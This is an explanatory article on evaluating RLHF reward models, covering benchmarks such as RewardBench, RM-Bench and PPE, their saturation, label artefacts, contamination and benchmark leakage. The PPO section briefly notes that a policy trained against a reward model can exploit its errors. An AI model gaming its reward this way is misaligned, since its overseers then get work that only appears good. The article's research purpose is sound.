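# Held-out human preference data for evaluating reward models

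## Reward models and how a preference test scores them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training qualities that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This last step also passes on the reward model's errors. For example, if the reward model scores fluent nonsense above a plain correct answer, the language model is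 trained towards fluent nonsense.

Developers want to test a reward model before they rely on it. The usual test is a set of prompts and responses for which the test's builders have recorded which response is better. The tester counts how often the reward model's scores agree with that record. The test must use held-out data, meaning data that the developers did not use to train the reward model. A model trained on the test items may reproduce the recorded preferences from memory and still fail on new items.

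### Training on chosen and rejected responses

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word), with a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number.

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one chosen and one rejected. The label recording which is which may come from a person, a program that checks the responses, or another language model. Some projects collect longer rankings and break them into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

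None of these data contain a target score. Nobody has written down that a response deserves a 2.0; the record holds only that one response beat another. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model takes the probability that a judge prefers the first to be

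P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that the first response would win about 73 comparisons in 100.

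Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the response that scored 2.0 was chosen, the loss is 0.31. If the other response was chosen, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3.0 in favour of the chosen response gives 0.05, so pairs that the model already separates well change it little. When people disagree about a certain kind of pair, splitting 73 to 27, a gap of about 1.0 minimises the average loss.

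The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Each training pair also contains responses to the same prompt, so this training doesn't determine how the score of a poem should compare with the score of a proof. Tests of reward models therefore compare scores within one prompt.

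### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. The method requires generating N responses for each one shown. Lambert notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

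Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. In each round of training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. Another model, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized against it without limit can end up exploiting its mistakes. In PPO, the reward model always scores responses the policy has just produced, so the responses it scores change as the policy changes.

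Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the loop. It trains the policy on a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses, with the loss

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from the frozen starting model, and β is a constant that sets how closely training holds the policy to that starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. A language model trained with DPO can therefore serve as a kind of reward model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, tested many such models alongside ordinary reward models.

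DPO needs no separate reward model during training, but the preferred response in each pair must be labeled beforehand, and a reward model can do this. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt. They used the response the reward model scored highest as the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank in its ordering as the rejected one.

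These uses depend on different aspects of a reward model's behavior. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. Building DPO pairs as just described depends on the order of the scores. PPO also depends on their size, since a larger reward produces a larger update, and on how the reward model behaves on text generated after it was tested.

### Numbers, verdicts and LLM judges

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write their verdict as text instead of outputting a number through a special layer. They sometimes reason in writing first, and some developers train models specially for this. An LLM judge is a language model simply prompted to say which response is better, or to grade one. Lambert treats the two as one family, and the line between them is thin. He prints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to weigh helpfulness,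 accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, explain itself briefly, and finish with a code for the first response, the second, or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, which suggests that these tend to sway judges.

Testing an LLM judge takes some extra care when the test was designed for models that output numerical scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which evaluates LLM judges, shows each judge the prompt and four responses in shuffled order, asks for the best, and averages the results of three runs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, tests generative models both by having them pick the best of four responses and by having them rate each response alone. It reports the better result for each model, which gives generative models one more attempt than ordinary reward models get.

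The evidence is mixed on whether language models prompted as judges are worse than ordinary reward models. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower on reward model benchmarks. But when Frick and colleagues measured agreement with human votes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 67.7% as a judge, while the best ordinary reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%.

Benchmark builders also use LLM judges to produce labels. A test with such labels measures agreement with the judge that made them, so the meaning of a reward model's high score depends on which judge was used.

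### One test item, from prompt to accuracy

Malik and colleagues print an item from their mathematics category. The prompt gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. One response concludes that it is acute and scalene because every angle is below 90° and no two are equal. Three other responses call the triangle obtuse, and one of them claims that 80° is greater than 90°. The builders found such items by majority vote over the models' answers and checked every one by hand. The acute scalene response is labeled chosen, and the other three are labeled rejected. These are correctness labels because they depend on whether the answer is right, not on taste.

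The tester now gives a reward model the prompt four times, each time with a different response, and compares the four scores. The scores below are for two imaginary reward models.

| Response | Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute scalene | Chosen | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Obtuse (first) | Rejected | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Obtuse (second) | Rejected | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Obtuse (third) | Rejected | 1.1 | 1.1 |

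Model A gets the item right because it gives the chosen response the highest score. Model B gets it wrong even though it scores the chosen response above two of the three rejected ones, because the rule gives no partial credit. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, so 700 out of 1,000 is 70%. The size of the gap between scores does not affect accuracy. Model A would still be right if the chosen response scored 1.11 and the best rejected one 1.10, and Model B's error would count the same if it had given the wrong triangle a 5.0.

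An accuracy figure is hard to read without the chance level, the accuracy of a model that scores at random. With two responses, the chosen one comes out on top half the time, so chance is 50%. With four responses there are 24 possible orders, all equally likely under random scoring, and the chosen response is first in six of them. Chance is 25%. (It is tempting to reason that the chosen response must win three coin tosses and arrive at one in eight. But the three comparisons share the chosen response's score, so they are not independent: a response that has beaten two rivals probably has a high score and will more often than not beat the third.)

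Frick and colleagues tested a deliberately crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. It averaged 46%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. On items with four responses, where guessing would average 25%, the same score would be nearly twice the chance level. Malik and colleagues give this lower chance level as a reason for using four responses, because it leaves more room between the scores of a random model and a strong one. The extra room helps most in categories so hard that good models would otherwise score close to chance.

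### Why a benchmark stands in for training

A more direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and evaluate the result. Frick and colleagues call this the "ultimate test" but "prohibitively expensive". They ran it once, and cost limited them to nine reward models. Each reward model scored the same 128,000 responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate language model on each reward model's preference pairs, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days.

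RewardBench, by comparison, contains 5,970 responses. A reward model scores each one once, and the evaluation needs no training or voters. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the scoring step alone covered more than twenty times as many responses.

One PPO training run is not enough to judge a reward model, because the outcome also depends on settings such as the learning rate, and a poor result may be due to those settings. Malik and colleagues therefore tried a variety of settings and reported the best result for each reward model. They put 17 reward models through PPO but had trained 120, varying the starting model, the data and the number of passes over the data. A developer making choices like these needs to evaluate each candidate within hours, which a benchmark makes possible. However, a benchmark measures agreement with recorded labels, and the developer has to hope that higher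 agreement goes with better results from PPO.

One question to ask of any such benchmark is whether its labels are right. The triangle's label plainly is. Lambert's textbook also prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish for the reader to compare. No check can settle which is better, so a label could only record what somebody preferred. People's preferences differ, and Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on older test sets with human labels has a ceiling of between 60% and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. A reward model that scores 65% on such a set may be mediocre, or it may be about as good as the labels allow.

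The other question is whether the score predicts how useful the reward model will be in training. A reward model can correctly rank the triangle responses and thousands like them, yet still be a poor guide for a policy whose responses drift away from those in the test. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for strong RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

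## Why earlier benchmarks stopped separating reward models

Before 2024, developers usually tested a new reward model on validation data from another group's RLHF project, such as Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons or OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Annotator disagreement limited accuracy on those sets, and newer collections such as UltraFeedback and Nectar included training data but no test set. RewardBench provided a test set in March 2024. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, and opened a public leaderboard. In May 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for evaluating the strongest reward models.

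### What RewardBench contained

Most of the prompts came from evaluations that already existed.

| Category | Pairs | Main sources | Usual basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | Stronger model over weaker, or higher GPT-4 rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | Close GPT-4 ratings, or trick pairs written to fool LLM judges |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, new refusal prompts | Refusal of harmful requests, compliance with harmless ones |
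| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack, PRM800K | Working code over buggy code, correct solution over wrong one |

RewardBench labeled its response pairs semi-automatically. For 100 of the Chat prompts, it took the response from GPT-4 Turbo as chosen and the one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, as rejected. The two models had win rates of 97.7% and 26.5% on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a language model. For MT-Bench prompts, RewardBench used existing GPT-4 ratings, pairing a response rated 10 with one rated 1 in the easiest subset, and a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6 in the hardest.

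People then read the pairs and removed the bad ones, about a tenth in the case of MT-Bench. In that benchmark's hardest subset, the responses differed mostly in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and the checkers kept GPT-4's judgment if they could see some reason for it. The check therefore caught factual errors and gibberish, but the labels still reflected GPT-4's preferences.

Lambert and colleagues begin their list of limitations by saying that "we lack human preference data". They also warned that models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data, and that the format of the reasoning pairs might reveal the correct answer. They did add a fifth section of about 17,000 comparisons from the older test sets, most of them with human labels, but gave it half weight because the data were noisy. The top open models of the time reached only about 75% on that section. The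 averages quoted below cover only the four main categories.

### Saturation

RewardBench's Chat category was nearly solved from the start. Of the 20 best open models in the RewardBench paper, 18 scored above 90% on it. Two of them scored 96.9% and 98.3%, a difference of five pairs out of 358. Chat Hard left more room for improvement, as the best open model overall, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 76.8% on it.

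That room for improvement lasted a few months. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 91.4% on Chat Hard and 93.8% on average, which put it first on the leaderboard in October 2024. After filtering their training data further, they reached 96.8%, but they did not release that version. They wanted to test it in RLHF first, and they could not say whether the higher score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark. I think this illustrates saturation in practice, when scores still rise but even the people who raised them can't interpret the increase.

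By May 2025 the top models scored above 95%, leaving less than five points to gain. If some of the labels are wrong, a reward model can gain part of those points only by agreeing with the mistakes.

### Artefacts in the pairs

An artefact is a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses but is unrelated to quality. Wang and colleagues point to two in RewardBench.

In the mathematics pairs, the chosen response gives its final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command, while the rejected response gives it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that scores boxed answers slightly higher can get these pairs right without being able to check a derivation. Mathematics makes up half of the Reasoning score, and therefore an eighth of the overall average.

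The other artefact comes from GPT-4's role in the labels. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences learns to reproduce them, which raises its score on pairs that GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4's ratings directly decided only 37 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs and 68 of the Chat pairs. But those 37 pairs are together worth about two points of the overall average, more than the 1.6 points by which Skywork's best model led Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a far larger competitor.

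RewardBench's results fit the complaint. Starling-RM-34B, whose developers trained it on GPT-4's rankings, got 91.9% of the 37 GPT-4-rated pairs right. It scored 31.3%, well below chance, on LLMBar's "Neighbor" pairs, where the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction. This is suggestive at best, since 37 pairs are few and the Neighbor pairs are harder for most models. But difficulty alone does not explain the gap, because Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 67.6% on the GPT-4-rated pairs and 83.6% on the Neighbor pairs.

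### The Skywork contamination case

While Liu and colleagues were writing up their model, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset, and nobody had copied them from RewardBench.

The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues the text by writing a plausible user request, then answers it. Magpie Ultra used Llama 3.1 405B Instruct for this. The reward model ArmoRM then scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the test's prompts and so reproduced some of them when inventing requests. Liu and colleagues say the root cause remains unclear. RewardBench also overlaps with training data because some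 of its sources, such as LLMBar, contain prompts from popular training sets like Alpaca.

To measure the overlap, Liu and colleagues ran a script from the RewardBench maintainers that searches for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) shared by a training prompt and a test prompt, with n from 7 to 13. The method is crude because it can match unrelated prompts that both contain a common phrase, such as the seven-word "What is the best way to learn", and can miss a paraphrase that shares no such run with the test prompt. The table gives the counts and their shares of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts.

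| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of the test | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 13% | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 23% | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, second version | 460 | 15% | 445 |

For the second version, Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra only. The number of flagged training prompts fell by 92%, but the number of test prompts with a match fell by only about a third. The two counts can fall by different amounts because one training prompt may match several test prompts. For example, RewardBench repeats each of its 164 coding problems in six programming languages. The remaining matches were spread across the other sources, and Liu and colleagues judged them probably benign.

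Liu and colleagues then retrained both of their models on the cleaned data. Scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger, whereas they should have dropped if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every remaining match as well made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs carried preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels.

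That is plausible, because a shared prompt does not reveal the answer. The reward model had trained on ArmoRM's preference between two Llama responses, and RewardBench compares two other responses to the same prompt. This is weaker contamination than a leaked pair with its label. The experiment is also not a clean comparison, because the retrained models used a small validation set to decide when to stop, while the paper describes a fixed two passes over the data for the originals. I conclude that there is no evidence that the overlap helped Skywork, but that RewardBench could no longer be called unseen, because Preference 700K, which many developers had used to train models on the leaderboard, matched more than a quarter of it.

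### Prompts shared with the final exam

RewardBench took its prompts from many of the standard evaluations that researchers use to validate reward model benchmarks, which would be a problem even if a reward model's training data were perfectly clean. To validate a benchmark, researchers check whether its scores correlate with how well language models that use the reward models perform on these evaluations. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, PRM800K (whose questions come from the MATH dataset) and HumanEvalPack (a multilingual extension of the coding test HumanEval) supply 1,826 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, or 61%.

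A reward model could judge well on AlpacaEval prompts because it has seen many like them, but poorly elsewhere. It would score well on RewardBench's Chat category, which includes AlpacaEval prompts, and it would also select good responses when tested on AlpacaEval. The benchmark would therefore appear to predict usefulness, but the prediction would fail on prompts from actual users. Malik and colleagues argue for new prompts on these grounds, since without them anyone who claims a correlation has to rule out that the shared prompts produced it. They do not quantify how much shared prompts inflate the correlation, and the effect may be small for some skills. For example, a reward model that can tell working code from buggy code on HumanEval problems can probably do so on other problems.

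Once a benchmark becomes the standard, developers choose data and methods by their score on it. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared eight loss functions on RewardBench, found averages from 87.6% to 93.8%, and kept the one that scored highest. The test shapes the model this way even though no test items enter the training data. Malik and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they plotted scores on RewardBench against scores on RewardBench 2. The two scores correlated closely for reward models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either benchmark. The correlation was weaker for other people's models, which they interpreted as possible "metric capture" by the original RewardBench. However, those models also differ more in how they were built, which could explain the weaker correlation.

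The size of the drop between the two benchmarks is even weaker evidence. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model fell from 93.8% to 75.8%, but the chance level also fell, from 50% to 25%. More worryingly, Frick and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

### Harder pairs from old prompts

The quickest fix was to keep the same kinds of prompts and make the two responses harder to tell apart. *RM-Bench* (2024) covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, much as RewardBench does. For the chat pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, and the rejected one is a copy with a targeted error inserted, sometimes by changing one word. People confirmed which was correct. Because both responses come from the same model, a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing.

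The benchmark also varies style separately from correctness. Each response comes in a concise form, a long form, and a long form with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison counts as easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style and hard when the wrong response does. One of Wang and colleagues' reward models scored a concise correct response above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. That rate fell to 59.8% when the wrong response was long and to 54.9% when it was long and formatted, although the errors were the same.

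RM-Bench tested almost 40 reward models at its launch, and even the best struggled to beat chance on its hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model topped the original leaderboard with 70.1% overall, though it had scored 92.5% on RewardBench. On the hard comparisons it scored 46.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct response to questions in general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its builders intended it mainly for LLM judges, and the reward models in its original results scored only from 59.4% to 64.3%. ReWordBench, from 2025, is narrower: Malik and colleagues class it as a test of one attribute, giving typos as the example, and cite it for the "surprising brittleness" of reward models.

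These tests separated models again for a while. By May 2025, Wang and colleagues had reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench with ordinary reward models, and 85.5% and 78.6% with generative ones that wrote 32 critiques and averaged the scores. Their two best ordinary models ranked in a different order on each test. The model trained on multilingual data led on RM-Bench, 82.4% to 79.9%, but the one trained on English data led on JudgeBench, 73.7% to 69.4%. Style explained much of the RM-Bench result, since the English model was ahead on easy comparisons and well behind on hard ones. Which model is better depends on how much resistance to length and formatting matters to the person choosing.

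These changes did not make the prompts new. Malik and colleagues list both RM-Bench and ReWordBench as having neither human nor unseen prompts, and RM-Bench takes its coding problems from HumanEvalPack, as RewardBench does. Harder response pairs can postpone saturation, but they don't address prompts that a model has already seen in training or that reappear in the evaluation of the policy.

### What "unseen" can guarantee

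For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took most prompts from unreleased user conversations and ensured that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. This addresses the problem of shared prompts. However, the prompts were unseen only when they were collected, and reward models could train on them once the benchmark was published.

*Beyond Rubrics* shows how soon a published test can become development material. The researchers used 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 categories to develop written instructions for LLM judges, then tested the judges on the remaining 1,263 items. This was legitimate research, since they kept the two sets separate and reported the split openly. But the instructions were developed on items built the same way as the test items, which gave the judges an advantage that an ordinary reward model on the leaderboard may not have had.

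Outright leakage is worse, and the evidence for it grew stronger in November 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models (language models before any chat training) a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after answering. Some wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order, with the answers. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input. By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also copied a typo, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

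They then recomputed the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last of the four. The correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might well have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. I wouldn't take the new order as the true one, but the change shows that the original order depended on items that at least one model could recite.

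None of these four is a reward model, but developers build reward models from existing language models, and the reward models inherit any text the language models have memorised. A team can inspect every pair in its own preference data, as Skywork's did, and still start from a model that has memorised the HumanEval solutions. RewardBench and RM-Bench both test whether reward models can distinguish correct solutions to such problems from faulty ones.

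Overlap checks depend on which data the checker can see. The n-gram search needs the training text, and developers of open-weight models rarely publish all of it. The continuation test used by Qin and colleagues needs only the model, but it can miss a lot, and they stress that finding no match does not establish that the training data were clean. The test can also raise false alarms. All four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande because it consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can easily write the other.

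Test sets can be hidden so that there is no public copy, but how well this works depends on what is hidden and from whom. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, checks rules that do not appear in the agent's instructions. One task asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the checking program enforces. Using an automatic judge, Qin and colleagues found signs that it recalled hidden rules during normal work in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. The tests were not in the agent's instructions, but the dataset was available online, so a set that never leaves its owner's server would be much safer.

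When a test set is fully secret, everyone else has to trust the owner's labels. Outsiders found the boxed answers and GPT-4's influence in RewardBench because they could read the data. A secret set also becomes less secret with use, since sending the prompts to a company's model over the internet shows them to the company.

Collecting new items avoids these problems as long as the items are newer than the models being tested. Altering existing tasks is a version of this that takes less work. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, and in a replication by Qin and colleagues, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered tasks. Part of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Entirely new items don't depend on the old ones, but they make scores from different editions hard to compare unless someone reruns the old models.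 Each edition also needs new labels, which cost more when people have to read two responses and say which they prefer than when a program can check the answer.

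## Human prompts and human judgements as test data

The phrase "human preference data" conflates where a test item's prompt came from with who decided which response is better. The two are independent, so a benchmark's builders can take questions from real users and have a program mark the responses, or they can have people choose between two responses to an exam question. Fresh prompts help with the contamination described above, but the builders still have to decide what the labels should record.

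Malik and colleagues use "human prompt" to mean a message that a person typed to a chatbot in ordinary use, as opposed to a question written for a test. Without that restriction, the term would also cover the MATH dataset, because people wrote every problem in it. The table shows whether the prompts and the judgements in each of the main benchmarks are human. RMB is a reward model benchmark from 2024. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick and colleagues released in October 2024, has two separate halves. HelpSteer3-Preference is a set of more than 40,000 comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected mainly for training.

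| Benchmark | Where the prompts came from | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing evaluations | Working code, correct solutions, refusals, GPT-4 ratings, or the stronger model |
| RMB | Users, but not unseen | Preferences of people or of an LLM judge |
| PPE, human half | Users of Chatbot Arena, unseen | The vote of the user who wrote the prompt |
| PPE, correctness half | Five existing benchmarks | Each benchmark's own checking program |
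| HelpSteer3-Preference | Users, from published conversations | Three to five annotators per item |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% from users, unseen | Correctness checks by programs, models and people |

HelpSteer3-Preference and RewardBench 2 both draw on WildChat, a large collection of users' conversations with chatbots. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the published part, which models may already have been trained on, while RewardBench 2 uses unreleased conversations. The entry for RMB follows the RewardBench 2 paper, which puts agreement with people and agreement with an LLM judge in one class, so the entry doesn't show whether a score reflects the preferences of people or of an LLM.

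### Votes from the people who asked

On Chatbot Arena, the person who types the prompt also votes on the responses, and can declare a tie. The voter knows what they wanted from the question, while an outside annotator has to guess.

For the human half of PPE, Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information, and conversations that OpenAI's moderation system flagged as harmful, and kept 16,038 of the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, fewer than three each on average. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, but 55% are in English and 85% are in the six most common languages. The remaining languages average about 20 votes each, too few to show how well a reward model does in any one of them.

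All 20 models were popular and ranked well on Chatbot Arena, and most had already gone through some form of RLHF. Frick and colleagues expected reward models to find responses from such models harder to tell apart. Two strong chatbots often give responses that differ only in emphasis or layout, unlike the strong and weak models that RewardBench paired.

Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they compute accuracy. This makes the chance level 50%, but it also removes the comparisons in which the voter judged the two responses equal. As a result, a reward model is not penalized for giving very different scores to two equally good responses.

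An ensemble of LLM judges did best, agreeing with 68.6% of the votes. The wording of a judge's instructions also affected the results. GPT-4o mini reached 66.5% with the judge prompt from Arena-Hard, a test of chat models, and 62.8% with the one from AlpacaEval.

Frick and colleagues also used each judge's choices to rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the ranking from the votes. By this measure, the same ensemble looks nearly perfect, with a Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.97. Wrong guesses for and against a chatbot cancel out in a ranking, but both lower accuracy. A judge can therefore be good at predicting which chatbot people prefer and still be unreliable on individual pairs of responses.

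### Thirty-two responses to one question

The other half of PPE contains no votes. Frick and colleagues wanted rejected responses with mistakes that models make on their own. Earlier benchmarks often used rejected responses made by damaging a good response or changing the prompt, and a reward model may find these planted errors easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

They took up to 500 random questions from each of five benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions such as a required format). Four language models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered their own random draw of questions, 32 times per question. Each benchmark's checker then marked every response right or wrong.

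Next, they dropped questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its attempts, with exceptions for benchmarks that have very few valid options. With 32 attempts, this left questions with 4 to 28 correct responses. They set the lower limit because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer after nonsensical reasoning, and a reward model could reasonably give such a response a low score. After a final random draw, the set held 2,555 questions and 81,760 responses.

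Having 32 responses per question allows a test that resembles best-of-N sampling. For every K from 1 to 32, the tester draws K of the responses, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and records how often it is correct. With a perfect reward model, accuracy could only rise with K, since a larger draw is more likely to include a correct response. But a larger draw is also more likely to include a wrong response that an imperfect reward model overrates, so accuracy can fall. Frick and colleagues saw it fall for many reward models on MBPP-Plus. They add that choosing from 32 responses shifts a model's output about as far from normal as PPO training does.

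LLM judges cannot easily compare 32 responses at once, so PPE also includes five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average accuracy on these pairs, 69%, ranging from 79% on MATH to 59% on GPQA. The much larger Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49% on the programming pairs, no better than guessing.

The labels in this half are as reliable as the programs that check the answers, but the prompts are among the best-known in the field and so are prone to contamination. To address this, Frick and colleagues propose repeating the procedure on other benchmarks as those become standard. For the human half, they propose collecting new votes, which would also add newer chatbots.

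### Annotators with instructions

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators independently compare two responses to each prompt, each from a different one of 17 language models. Annotators rated the pair on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both responses as invalid. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models.

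More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for other languages needed fluency. They also followed written guidelines. Wang and colleagues told code annotators, for example, to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed established style conventions. Unlike votes on Chatbot Arena, which reflect whatever mattered to the person who asked, these labels record a qualified reader's judgement of how well a response meets a stated standard.

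Wang and colleagues then removed every item for which any annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining item, they kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and averaged them, or discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the final label favours the second response, with no record that two of the five annotators preferred the first.

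Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The weighted version counts large differences much more heavily than small ones, so it falls only a little when two people each find a different response slightly better. Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outliers and disputed items, so it describes the cleaned data and is a poor guide to how often two people agree when they first see a pair.

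The firm that supplied the annotators may also have affected the labels. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and code questions, and these annotators' scores cluster around "better" for one side or the other. The firm Translated managed the annotators for other languages, whose scores cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, though they note that the prompts in other languages may also have been easier.

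### How far disagreement limits accuracy

If people disagree about which response is better, no reward model can match all their votes. Suppose that 75% of voters would prefer the first of two responses. A reward model that always picks the more popular response then agrees with a randomly chosen voter 75% of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen voters agree less often than that:

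0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

The ceiling on accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. If the agreement rate is a, and every pair of responses divides people to the same degree, the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the ceiling is a. Other patterns of disagreement give ceilings between these two values.

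Running this calculation in reverse shows that 68.6% on PPE would be the best possible result only if two Arena users agreed on just 57% to 69% of pairs. That is plausible for responses from strong chatbots, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older test sets at 60% to 70%. But each comparison in PPE has only one vote, so nobody can calculate from the data how often a second voter would have agreed. Frick and colleagues argue that a large number of votes mitigates the noise in individual labels, but it only makes the average score more precise, without making any label less noisy.

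Direct measurements of agreement are scarce, and they depend on which pairs people compared. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people independently compare responses to legal questions. The participants agreed 79% of the time with ties counted and 84% without them, which by the reasoning above would put the ceiling between 84% and 91%. However, the check covered only about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), and the pairs had already been filtered for a clear difference in quality. Agreement on unfiltered chat responses is probably lower.

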